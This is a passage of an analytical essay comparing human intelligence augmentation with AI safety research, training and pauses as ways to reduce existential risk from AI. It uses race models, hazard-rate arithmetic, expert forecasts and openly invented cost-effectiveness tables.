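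He gives the best reply himself in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which lists every way he could think of that augmentation might increase the danger. He doesn't believe many of the items, though some worry him. The relevant item is that people who can't experiment have trouble using extra ability. AI researchers can refine systems that partly work, combine a new training method with many existing designs, and divide the work among large teams. Alignment researchers often advance by finding a reason why some class of solutions must fail, and each of them has to understand the earlier reasons before adding another.

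Extremely able people might therefore speed up alignment considerably, while a larger number of fairly able people would mostly speed up AI. This would favour strong augmentation over gains of a few points, although a small gain across a whole population also adds people at the top. The two fields also differ less than either argument suggests, because at least part of safety research allows many attempts. Anthropic's AI agents, for example, made progress on measurable alignment failures by trial and error.

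Another argument is that AI progress depends more on computing power than on ideas, so more intelligence would speed it up only a little. Ajeya Cotra's simple model, in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, gives a rough estimate of the effect. If augmentation doubled the effective amount of labour while computing power stayed the same, AI methods would improve about 1.4 times as fast (√2). If safety research needed only people, its speed would double. These speeds almost exactly match the last row of the table.

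The weakness of this argument is that safety researchers also need chips for experiments. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes "Red" research, which scales up proven ideas in large data centres, from "Blue" research, which looks for new principles, often with ordinary computers. Cleverer staff would speed up Red research relatively little and Blue research much more, and a Blue discovery might greatly reduce the computing power that dangerous AI requires. AI progress is also speeding up without augmentation. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

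### Researchers who know when they are wrong

Yudkowsky and Soares care more about whether people can recognise a correct solution than about speed. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they point out that scientists often defend a favourite theory until the evidence against it becomes overwhelming, and sometimes afterwards. This usually only delays progress, but they think that with superintelligence, the overwhelming evidence would be human extinction.

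Their example of a better way is Einstein, who worked out general relativity from little evidence, long before satellite clocks confirmed it. The augmented people they hope for would still make mistakes but would no longer be systematically overconfident in unfamiliar fields.

The race model leaves this out, because it treats safety as finished once the work is done. A better measure is:

chance of success = chance that safety is ready first × chance that the solution is right

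If safety has a 50 percent chance of winning the race, and only 20 percent of the solutions that researchers trust are right, the chance of success is 10 percent. If better judgement raised that share to 40 percent, the chance of success would double, even if research went no faster. AI developers would gain less from better judgement because they can usually test whether a system performs well.

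But nobody knows whether a higher IQ brings this kind of judgement. Benson-Tilsen lists the possibility that people who are cleverer than everybody around them become overconfident and stop listening to criticism. A community of augmented people might also share mistakes, and everyone else might trust them too much.

He also hopes that greater intelligence would slow AI by changing researchers' minds. Most leaders of AI research don't want to kill everyone, so they might stop if they understood the danger better. They would also find it harder to dismiss warnings from people who were obviously more able and better informed. He admits that clever people can talk themselves into false beliefs that suit them, but thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete.

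A commenter on his list found this implausible. The commenter estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145 (later lowered to about 7.5 million to allow for differences between countries), yet almost none work on reducing the risk from AI. The commenter inferred that intelligence does little to improve people's judgement about which problems matter. This conclusion is too strong, because many of those people may have considered the risk and thought it small, or had no suitable job available. Still, the numbers are a reason not to expect able people to choose safety work without encouragement.

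### Where the reversal test fails

In 2006, Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the reversal test as a general answer to objections of this kind. Under the test, anyone who thinks raising a trait would be bad has to consider whether lowering it would be good. If it wouldn't, they have to explain why the present level is best. Someone with no explanation may just prefer things as they are.

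Benson-Tilsen applies the test to AI, arguing that making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be ideal. Raising intelligence would therefore probably reduce the risk.

Anyone who accepts the race model can reject the first step. If people became less able, and both safety research and AI ran at 80 percent of their present speed, safety would take 25 years and dangerous AI 18.75. The law would still take 12 years, so it would arrive almost seven years before dangerous AI instead of three. Lower intelligence would reduce the danger from AI in this case, but it would be a terrible policy because people need intelligence for everything else. An objector can therefore consistently believe that augmentation is good overall but raises this one risk.

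Someone could also think that a change in either direction would be dangerous. Laws, professional norms and ways of persuading people have developed around the abilities people have now. Benson-Tilsen notes that a rapid change could disrupt them, which is the kind of explanation the test requires. The objection is much weaker against a gain of a few points spread over several decades, because institutions would have time to adjust.

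Even when the test succeeds, it supports only the claim that augmentation would help. A funder still needs to know whether augmentation would help more than spending the same money on safety research.

### Why AI might gain more

Augmented people might choose to work on AI. AI companies offer money and status, and the work suits people who like ambitious technical puzzles. Benson-Tilsen assumes that augmentation would be open to everyone, because restricting it would be unfair and probably impractical. A funder therefore could not reserve it for future safety researchers. He also points out that people have kept joining AI companies after years of public warnings.

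The effect depends on the proportion of augmented people who choose each field. Suppose 19,400 people work on making AI more powerful, alongside the estimated 600 in technical AI safety, who make up 3 percent of the total. If 1,000 augmented researchers arrive and 30 choose safety, both fields grow by 5 percent. If 100 choose safety, it grows by 17 percent and capabilities research by less than 5 percent, even though nine out of ten newcomers went into capabilities. Safety grows faster than capabilities research as long as augmented people choose it more often than today's researchers do. But if progress is proportional to the number of researchers, s / a in this example is only about 1.11, which is not enough for safety to win the race.

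Benson-Tilsen replies that a society that directs its most capable people into dangerous work already has a serious problem, and may need more intelligence to solve it. This helps only if someone solves the problem before the augmented people choose their careers. Fellowships are a more practical answer, if they attract people who would not otherwise have worked on safety.

The next objection is that if augmentation mainly speeds up theory, it adds most to the AI research that governments are least able to regulate. Sandberg compares past attempts to control technology and finds that bans tend to work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when one body can decide and enforce the rules. An international agreement banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them, but the US government failed to contain advanced encryption in the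 1990s because code is easy to copy and send abroad. A theorist with a laptop is also much harder to find than a giant data centre.

One answer is that a new theory becomes dangerous only when somebody builds a system, which currently takes many chips. Governments could therefore limit chips and leave theorists alone for a time. Each discovery that reduced the number of chips needed would make the limits less effective, and Sandberg concludes that none of the bans he studied was completely effective.

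Public institutions are also slow for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Officials have other crises, countries have to negotiate, and voters need time to take in an unfamiliar danger. Most adults alive today would not be augmented. Benson-Tilsen compares the result to tax evasion, where regulators lose control once the people they regulate get good enough at avoiding them.

On the other side, he argues that a richer society would have more resources to monitor AI developers, and that if everyone had access to augmentation, the majority who oppose reckless research would become more capable too. Both effects would take many years. Governments could act on the race model sooner by starting the slow work first. If they began the 12-year law seven years before augmentation sped up both fields by 50 percent, the law would need another 5 years and dangerous AI another 5.3, so the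 law would arrive just in time. With a head start of less than six years, the law would still come too late.

Augmentation might also make AI companies hurry, for fear that augmented people would replace or restrain them. Benson-Tilsen, who argues for augmentation, predicts the opposite, because there would be less reason to gamble on AI if millions of exceptionally able people were already curing diseases. But that would give the companies a reason to slow down only after the cures arrived, and they would still want to make money.

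### Intelligence before morality

Julian Savulescu, who thinks parents should select the child with the best prospects, has also warned about enhancing intelligence alone. In a 2008 paper, he and Ingmar Persson argued that it is easier to do great harm than great good, and that scientific progress keeps giving more people the means to do great harm. They thought cognitive enhancement would speed up that progress, and that this would be dangerous until people had also found and used effective ways to improve moral character.

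A few malicious people could be enough to cause a catastrophe, so enhancement could raise the risk without making anyone more malicious. If 1,000 people are able to cause a catastrophe, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the yearly risk is about 1 percent. If enhancement raises their number to 10,000, the risk rises to almost 10 percent.

This argument applies more directly to engineered viruses than to frontier AI, which currently takes a large organisation to build. With AI, carelessness may be a bigger problem than malice. Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength. The result would be disastrous, though the child might do little damage if they also had an adult's self-control.

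He replies that judgement and wisdom are themselves difficult mental tasks, and that good values depend partly on understanding, so more intelligence could improve all three. But laboratories can only select for traits they can measure, and they can measure IQ much better than wisdom. Selecting for IQ might also lower conscientiousness, given the negative genetic correlation between the two.

Waiting for moral enhancement also has drawbacks, because nobody has shown that it works and AI developers would not wait. Yudkowsky and Soares would instead start with visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly, and have them work in an institution with well-designed incentives. They accept that others may reasonably fear a grab for power. Because somebody would have to choose the participants, their plan avoids much of Persson and Savulescu's objection but conflicts with Benson-Tilsen's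 commitment to open access.

### What a year's delay is worth

None of these arguments includes a measured value for s or a. Two researchers have tried to estimate a related quantity, which is how much getting advanced AI sooner or later would change total risk.

GiveWell's *Differential technological development*, a 2015 blog post, starts from a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, including 5 percentage points from AI. The model spreads the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015, and assumes that safe AI would end all those other dangers. Having it a year sooner would then avoid:

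14 / 85 ≈ 0.165 percentage points of risk

Speeding up AI by a year would be worthwhile unless it raised the risk from AI by more than 0.165 percentage points, or 3.3 percent of the original risk. In the post's example, 20 more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, from 5 percent to 2.5 percent. Each lost year of research would therefore raise the risk by 0.125 points, which is less than 0.165, so faster AI would be slightly safer.

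The answer is sensitive to the assumptions behind it. One reader believed the risk from AI was ten times all the others combined. In that case, a year's speed-up would be harmful if it raised AI's risk by more than 0.12 percent of its value. The post's author had little confidence in the survey and pointed out that other dangers are unlikely to be spread evenly over the century.

McAleese (2022) used much more pessimistic numbers in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* He guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that alignment would take about 50 years to solve, so each year of research would remove 1 percentage point of risk. By Toby Ord's estimates, all dangers other than AI add less than 0.1 points a year, which makes delay clearly better. The main difference from the GiveWell model is that McAleese's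 value for a year of safety research is eight times as high, and neither value comes from data.

These models concern AI that arrives with less safety work done. If augmentation instead sped up safety research and AI development equally, researchers would finish the same amount of safety work before AI arrived. McAleese distinguishes state risks, such as asteroid strikes, which add up for as long as people remain exposed, from step risks, such as the one-off danger of creating superintelligence. An equal speed-up would shorten the exposure to asteroids without changing how much research is done before the AI step. But it would leave less time for laws and institutions, so its overall effect would depend on how much of AI safety has to come from them.

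### Clancy's model of dangerous science

The most detailed comparison of the benefits and dangers of faster science is about biology. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) considers the possibility that science will soon let small groups engineer deadly viruses. He calls the years after this becomes possible the "time of perils". More science would make this period start sooner, so he compares a world that pauses science for one year with a world that doesn't.

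He introduces the idea with a parent whose child is born as the time of perils begins. The parent could delay it by a year by pausing science. Let U be the value of a whole life and d the extra yearly chance of dying. Without the pause, the child faces the danger for one more year, and the grandchild will never be born if the child dies, so the expected loss is 2dU. In return, the grandchild's life is better by a proportion x because of higher income and y because of better health. Science should continue if:

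2dU < (x + y)U, or d < (0.125% + 0.261%) / 2 ≈ 0.19%

The full model covers the whole world and has more parameters:

- The time of perils begins in 15 years.
- Research takes 74 years to benefit the average person: 20 to become a technology and 54 to spread around the world.
- A year without science lowers later incomes by 0.25 percent and sets back progress in health by about seven months.
- Each year there is a 2 percent chance that something such as transformative AI makes past trends useless as a guide. Benefits 74 years away therefore count for only 22 percent of their value.

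Clancy based d on a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts) debated specialists. Up to 89 superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts answered the questions he used. They still disagreed widely after hearing each other's arguments.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of death per person per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
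| Yearly chance of human extinction | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |
| Return on science, leaving out extinction | 68 | 48 |
| Value of the future above which a pause is better | 19,000 to 91,000 years | 95 to 472 years |

The third row compares a dollar spent on science with a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The return stays positive until the extra chance of death reaches about 0.13 percent a year, more than three times the experts' figure. So even on the experts' forecasts, the benefits of science exceed the harm from pandemics that civilisation survives.

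Extinction changes the result because it would also destroy whatever comes after the present era. Clancy measures that future's value in years of the world's present wellbeing. On the experts' forecasts, a pause is better if the future is worth more than a century or a few centuries of present wellbeing, and many people would accept that it is. On the superforecasters' forecasts, the future would have to be worth at least 19,000 years. Critics of *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*, Clancy's online summary, thought even the higher thresholds were easy to reach, since people might settle other planets and become far more numerous.

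Clancy favours the superforecasters. In the tournament, people who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to expect less risk. Those most worried about AI also assigned much higher probabilities to natural disasters such as asteroid strikes, which suggests general pessimism. In an earlier study, experts' forecasts implied between 1.2 and 5.4 biological attacks from 2013 to 2022, when there was apparently one. This last comparison is thin evidence, and none of these findings directly tests a forecast of extinction.

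He puts the chance that the experts are right at one in four. If they are, he sees an even chance that new science is still needed to bring on the danger, and an even chance that faster science would not also help to end it:

0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%

He estimates a 6 percent chance that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction. As he acknowledges, this estimate doesn't settle the matter, because a 6 percent chance of a loss outweighs a 94 percent chance of a gain if the loss is more than about 15 times as large. He recommends speeding up science and reducing its dangers as separate goals.

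### What carries over to AI

Clancy left out the dangers of AI partly because companies, not universities, drive its progress. His figures for d therefore don't cover AI, and his 74-year delay is far too long for a safety method that a few companies could adopt at once. The high historical returns to research don't settle the question for AI either, because in his model a small risk of extinction can outweigh them.

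In his model, the time of perils has a 2 percent chance of ending each year, so it lasts about 50 years on average. If scientific progress makes it start a year earlier, people spend about 2 percent more time in danger. To make up for this, that progress has to cut the yearly risk of extinction by about 2 percent, but he estimates that a typical year of science cuts ordinary mortality by only 0.26 percent. The exact threshold would differ for AI, but a general increase in research ability would also have to reduce the danger by more than ordinary progress does.

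Clancy also considers that the dangerous discoveries may have already happened. Pausing science would then give no protection, and more science could only help. The equivalent for AI is that developers already have the ideas they need and mainly lack computing power. This case is the most favourable for augmentation, because augmented people could do little to bring dangerous AI closer and might still improve safety. But dangerous AI is also likely to arrive soonest in this case, perhaps before anyone has been augmented.

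## Safety gained per dollar, and how delay changes it

Augmented people may be ready too late to make AI safer, so a funder has to compare augmentation with options that work sooner. The comparison also depends on how much others already spend on each option.

### Where the money goes now

AI companies receive by far the most money. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue of $100 billion a year by July 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Total spending on frontier models and data centres is higher, since both companies also spend investors' money and have several large competitors.

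The US Congress spends about $90 billion a year on civilian research, across fields from cancer to rockets. By one estimate, only 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025. If each cost $300,000 a year in pay, computing and overheads (an invented figure), the field cost $330 million that year.

Augmentation aimed at reducing AI risk gets even less money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risk, planned to give $2 million to $4 million in 2026 to projects on human self-enhancement and empowerment. Fertility companies and medical researchers spend much more on related technology, but for other reasons. By these rough figures, AI safety gets about a hundred times as much money as augmentation aimed at AI risk, and the two AI companies earn about 300 times as much as is spent on AI safety.

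Benson-Tilsen sees this neglect as an opportunity. He would rather be the third person trying to speed up augmentation than the three-thousandth working on AI safety, and he suspects that the subject's bad reputation has left some easy projects undone. A simple model supports him. If the benefit of a field grows with the logarithm of its spending S, then:

marginal return = k / S

The constant k describes how useful the field is. If augmentation and AI safety had the same k, an extra dollar would do a hundred times as much good in augmentation, because S is a hundred times smaller there. But augmentation's k could be a thousand times smaller. Hardly anyone funds perpetual-motion machines, and the first million dollars spent on them would achieve nothing. Other funders may neglect a field because they have correctly decided that it won't work or will take too long.

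### The price of arriving late

Suppose dangerous AI has the same chance h of arriving each year, given that it has not arrived already. This chance is its hazard rate. The probability that it stays away for one year is 1 − h, for two years (1 − h)², and for t years (1 − h)^t. A solution that will be ready in year t therefore has a probability of (1 − h)^t of being in time. If extra money makes it ready in year t instead of a later year T, that probability rises by:

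(1 − h)^t − (1 − h)^T

With a hazard rate of 5 percent, a solution ready in year 50 has a 7.7 percent chance of being in time. Having it ready ten years earlier, in year 40, raises that chance by 5.2 percentage points, to 12.9 percent.

| Hazard rate | Even chance of dangerous AI within | Gain from year 50 to year 40 | Gain from year 4 to year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 6.4 points | 1.0 points |
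| 3% | 23 years | 7.8 points | 2.7 points |
| 5% | 14 years | 5.2 points | 4.3 points |
| 10% | 7 years | 1.0 points | 7.3 points |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.01 points | 10.2 points |

The gain from speeding up a slow project is largest, at 8.2 points, when the hazard rate of dangerous AI is about 2.2 percent. At lower rates, the solution will probably arrive in time anyway, and at much higher rates, it will probably be late even after the speed-up. At a hazard rate of 10 percent, a year gained at year 3 is worth about 49 times as much as a year gained at year 40.

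*The benefit of intervening sooner* (Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, 2022) uses a fuller version in which the solution's arrival date is uncertain. In its example, no solution arrives in the first 20 years after an augmentation method is invented. The augmented people then work through ten stages of alignment research, which take two years each on average. With a hazard rate of 5 percent, having the method in 5 years instead of 10 reduces the risk by 2.3 points, and having it in 10 years instead of 20 reduces it by 3.2 points. With a hazard rate of 10 percent, the first reduction is only 0.4 points.

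These figures are closer to upper limits than to forecasts. Benson-Tilsen assumes that dangerous AI is certain to be fatal without the solution, and says anyone who disagrees should scale the results down. He also notes that the augmented people might fail. If AI without the solution would cause a catastrophe 30 percent of the time, and the solution had a 20 percent chance of working, the 5.2-point gain would fall to 0.3 points. He also assumes that the plan does not affect how soon AI arrives. The gain would be smaller if augmented people sped up AI too, as they do in the race model.

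A constant hazard rate is also unrealistic, and nobody knows what the rate is. This uncertainty favours slow projects. Suppose a funder thinks hazard rates of 3 and 20 percent are equally likely. At the average rate of 11.5 percent, moving a solution from year 50 to year 40 adds only 0.5 percentage points. But averaging the gains at 3 and 20 percent gives 3.9 points, because almost all the benefit comes from the possibility that AI takes a long time. A funder who plans around a single best guess will therefore undervalue augmentation.

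### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports an April and May survey on when AI might outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such AI existed. If that happened, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance of it by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying by the 80 percent gives overall chances of 20, 40 and 60 percent. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

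Other forecasters expect powerful AI far sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Brendan Halstead of the same group, the AI Futures Project, had given a 60 percent chance that by January 2030 an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, and an 80 percent chance by January 2035.

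| Forecast | Period | Implied hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, AI better than very good professionals | 2026 to 2039 | About 2% |
| Expert panel, the same | 2039 to 2065 | About 3% |
| Halstead in August, fully automated programming | 2026 to January 2030 | About 24% |
| Halstead in August, the same | January 2030 to January 2035 | About 13% |
| Lifland and colleagues, AI better than top experts | November 2026 to the end of 2027 | 31% to 60% |

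AI that could cause a catastrophe might arrive before or after any of these milestones. The estimates depend heavily on which forecast is used. On the expert panel's figures, moving a solution from year 50 to year 40 would add about 7 percentage points to its chance of being in time. At a constant hazard rate of 31 percent a year, augmented people who were ready in 25 years would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of being in time.

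However, the 31 percent hazard rate is too high to use for all 25 years. If AI had still not surpassed top experts by 2035, present methods would probably have run into some obstacle, and the rate would be lower. The rate in Halstead's forecast falls similarly, from 24 percent a year to 13 percent.

Recent progress supports the shorter forecasts. Todd compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected AI to reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP.

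Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast mainly because METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. They estimate that AI's help with research has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of this below 4 percent even in their most aggressive forecast. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors. METR also says much of the evidence it saw has several plausible interpretations.

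Forecasts have also swung back and forth. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* shows that forecasters shortened their AGI timelines in 2023 and 2024, lengthened them in 2025, and shortened them again in early 2026. A laboratory with a 15-year stem cell project could not survive if its funders changed their plans each time the forecasts changed.

### Do the results of late 2026 settle the timing?

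In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen argues that nobody should be more than 80 percent confident that dangerous AI will arrive within 15 years. An 80 percent chance over 15 years equals a constant hazard rate of about 10 percent a year.

He thinks AI companies may still lack some of the ideas they need. He argues that their systems do well mainly where they have a lot of human work to imitate, and that they are much worse than people at learning from few examples and forming good new concepts. He also expects AI to speed up the most important research only a little, because programming is not what limits that research.

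The results of late 2026 weaken both arguments. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis with no human proof to imitate. Todd notes that in December 2024, the median respondent in a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers expected AI not to solve a problem of this kind until about 2054. METR's estimate that AI is responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic also suggests that AI helps with more than routine programming.

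Benson-Tilsen could reply that proving a theorem is different from inventing a concept that other mathematicians use. AI also gets unusually reliable feedback in mathematics, and METR measured improvement on well-specified tasks. The results therefore do not show that companies already have every idea they need, but they make an 80 percent chance within 15 years much easier to defend than when he wrote.

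His case for augmentation still holds in a weaker form. Even at a hazard rate of 10 percent, a solution that arrives in year 40 instead of year 50 is about one percentage point more likely to be in time. That gain shrinks to 0.06 percentage points after the earlier allowances for the chance that AI turns out harmless and the chance that the solution fails. Whether it is worth funding depends on what the same money could do elsewhere.

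### How a pause would change the comparison

A pause in frontier AI development would help slow projects most. Suppose a 20-year pause begins now and lowers the hazard rate from 10 percent to 1 percent. Some risk remains because some research would continue in secret or on small computers. Suppose also that augmented researchers will be ready in 25 years and a quicker safety method in three.

| | In time without a pause | In time with a 20-year pause |
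|---|---|---|
| Quicker safety method | 73% | 97% |
| Augmented researchers | 7% | 48% |

The quicker method is ten times as likely as the slower one to be in time without the pause, and twice as likely with it. If the augmentation programme started ten years into the pause, its chance of finishing in time would fall from 48 to 17 percent, so a government that wanted to use the pause this way would have to start at once. Benson-Tilsen points out that for anyone relying on a single long-term solution, finishing it a year sooner is worth as much as making the pause a year longer.

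Yudkowsky and Soares go further and say that augmentation is no use without a halt. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they write that the plan was never to win a race against the AI industry over the next six years. Even if AI less intelligent than people produced the necessary medical technology, the augmented researchers would still have to solve alignment and then build a safe system, under pressure from competitors who weren't waiting. They also want governments to use a halt to explore several approaches that don't depend on AI. They find augmentation the most promising of these, but invite people who oppose it to support the halt anyway.

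In the hazard model, augmentation without a pause has a small but nonzero chance of arriving in time. Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to right if the hazard rate is above 10 percent, but too pessimistic if it is the expert panel's 2 or 3 percent.

A long pause also adds risk. McAleese uses estimates that dangers such as engineered pandemics add a little under 0.1 percentage points of existential risk a year, so 30 years without the help of safe superintelligence might add 2 or 3 points. McAleese also expects enhanced researchers to come too late if AI progress is fast. To get some of their benefits in other ways, McAleese suggests turning safety problems into benchmarks so that trial and error works, and dividing hard problems so that many fairly able people can match a few exceptional ones.

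### Spreading the money

If nobody knows whether AI will arrive in two years or 40, funders might reasonably prepare for both. One commenter on *New cause area* accepted augmentation only as a hedge of this kind and a secondary strategy. Benson-Tilsen thinks philanthropists collectively make a simple mistake. Each decides that AI safety matters more than augmentation and gives everything to AI safety without checking what the others fund, so augmentation gets almost nothing, even if all of them would have wanted it to get 5 percent.

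This argument applies to the combined spending of all funders, and need not hold for each one. A donor with $1 million can't change the marginal returns much, so they will usually do the most good by giving all of it to whichever option now has the highest return. A government or very large foundation would use up the best opportunities in one field and then have to move to the next.

Funders also need to consider how much difference they could make in each case. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* compares a world where AI research is fully automated in 2027 with one where this happens by 2045. In the slower world, the safety community would have nearly 20 more years to understand the problem and build up resources, but it may be short of good ways to spend them. That is a reason to leave some ordinary safety research to later funders. It doesn't apply to embryo-based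 augmentation, because money spent on that in 2044 would come too late to produce adults by 2045.

### How much to spend altogether

The size of the whole budget is the subject of *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who is not the Jones of Jones and Summers. People in his model give up part of their consumption each year to reduce a single risk of extinction at the end of the period. In the main version:

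- the period is ten years and the risk is 1 percent;
- spending can remove at most half of that risk, and one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part;
- a life is worth $10 million, a standard figure in US government analysis, and future generations count for nothing.

The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective. The 15.8 percent figure rises to 16.9 percent if the danger is five years away, and falls to 10.2 percent if it is 20 years away, since there are more years in which to spend. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones puts the right amount at 1 percent of US GDP or more, which is over $310 billion a year and more than 900 times the rough figure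 for AI safety above.

The results appear too high even on Jones's own assumptions. He values the removable half of the risk at about 60 percent of one year's GDP, yet spending 15.8 percent a year for ten years adds up to 158 percent. The model seems to include only one year of lost consumption instead of ten. If this were corrected, the first dollar in the main version would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety for people now alive.

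There is still a case for spending more. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, the first dollar would buy about $2.10 worth of safety, or more if future people counted. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on catastrophic risks. But Jones assumed how effective spending would be, and his model includes only one kind of spending, so it cannot help a funder choose between fellowships and augmentation.

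### Four options on one scale

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, made an early attempt to compare particular programmes by modelling the cost-effectiveness of its training programmes and workshops. It measured the benefit in quality-adjusted research years, in which a year of work counts for more if the researcher is more able or the subject more relevant, and accounted for what participants would have done anyway. This measure helps in choosing between two fellowships. But nobody knows how much one research year reduces the probability of a catastrophe, so comparing these programmes with augmentation requires further guesses.

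The next table shows those guesses. Every number in it is invented, although the delays roughly follow the evidence on fellowships, public research and childhood.

| Option | Cost (invented) | Delay (invented) | Chance of success (invented) | Risk removed if successful (invented) | Risk added by side effects (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | $50 million | 2 years | 50% | 0.3 points | 0.05 points, from fellows who join capabilities research |
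| Public research institutions | $1 billion | 12 years | 60% | 1.5 points | 0.4 points, from discoveries that speed up AI |
| Strong augmentation | $500 million | 30 years | 20% | 10 points | 0.5 points, from augmented people who speed up AI |
| Frontier safety work | $100 million | 1 year | 60% | 0.5 points | 0.09 points, from methods that make AI more useful |

If s is the chance of success, b the risk removed and e the risk added, the safety return is:

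points per $100 million = (1 − h)^t × (s × b − e) × $100 million / cost

The calculation assumes the side effects arrive at the same time as the benefits. For strong augmentation at a hazard rate of 2 percent, it gives 0.98^30 × (0.2 × 10 − 0.5) / 5, or 0.164 points.

| Points per $100 million (from the invented numbers) | Hazard 2% | Hazard 10% | Hazard 30% | 30-year pause, hazard 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
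| Frontier safety work | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.147 | 0.208 |
| Safety training | 0.192 | 0.162 | 0.098 | 0.196 |
| Strong augmentation | 0.164 | 0.013 | Under 0.001 | 0.222 |
| Public research institutions | 0.039 | 0.014 | Under 0.001 | 0.044 |

Strong augmentation ranks first only with the long pause. Without it, augmentation would rank first only if the hazard rate were below about 1.2 percent. At a hazard rate of 2 percent, it would also rank first if its chance of success were 24 percent instead of 20, or if an adult method could be ready within 18 years. At 10 percent, even certain success would not be enough, and an adult method would have to be ready within four years for augmentation to rank first.

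The ranking of the two quick options is just as fragile. At a hazard rate of 10 percent, safety training ranks above frontier safety work if the frontier work's side effects are 0.13 points instead of 0.09. If those side effects exceed 0.3 points, frontier safety work does more harm than good. Training also ranks first if its chance of success is 56 percent instead of 50, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty about how many fellows would have entered the field anyway.

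Public research institutions do badly in the table because it leaves out their economic returns. The Congressional Budget Office's latest estimate is that $1 billion of borrowed money spent on civilian research would add about $3.6 billion to GDP over 30 years. A government could fund these institutions for that reason and treat any safety benefit as a bonus, but a foundation concerned only with AI risk would probably fund something else.

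A large funder would also face diminishing returns. Suppose each $100 million spent on training or frontier safety work buys 10 percent less safety than the previous $100 million. With a hazard rate of 2 percent, the best split of $1 billion would be $300 million for frontier safety work, $200 million for training and $500 million for augmentation. With a hazard rate of 10 percent, augmentation would get nothing until the two quick options had received more than $5 billion.

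The ranking also changes if alignment is much harder than the table assumes. Benson-Tilsen argues that when AI is likely to arrive soon and alignment is extremely difficult, quick projects will probably fail too, so being quick helps little. If everything except augmentation is only a third as likely to succeed as the table assumes, augmentation ranks first even at a hazard rate of 10 percent, though its return is still only 0.013 points per $100 million. Frontier safety work falls to 0.009, training falls to zero, and research institutions add to the risk.
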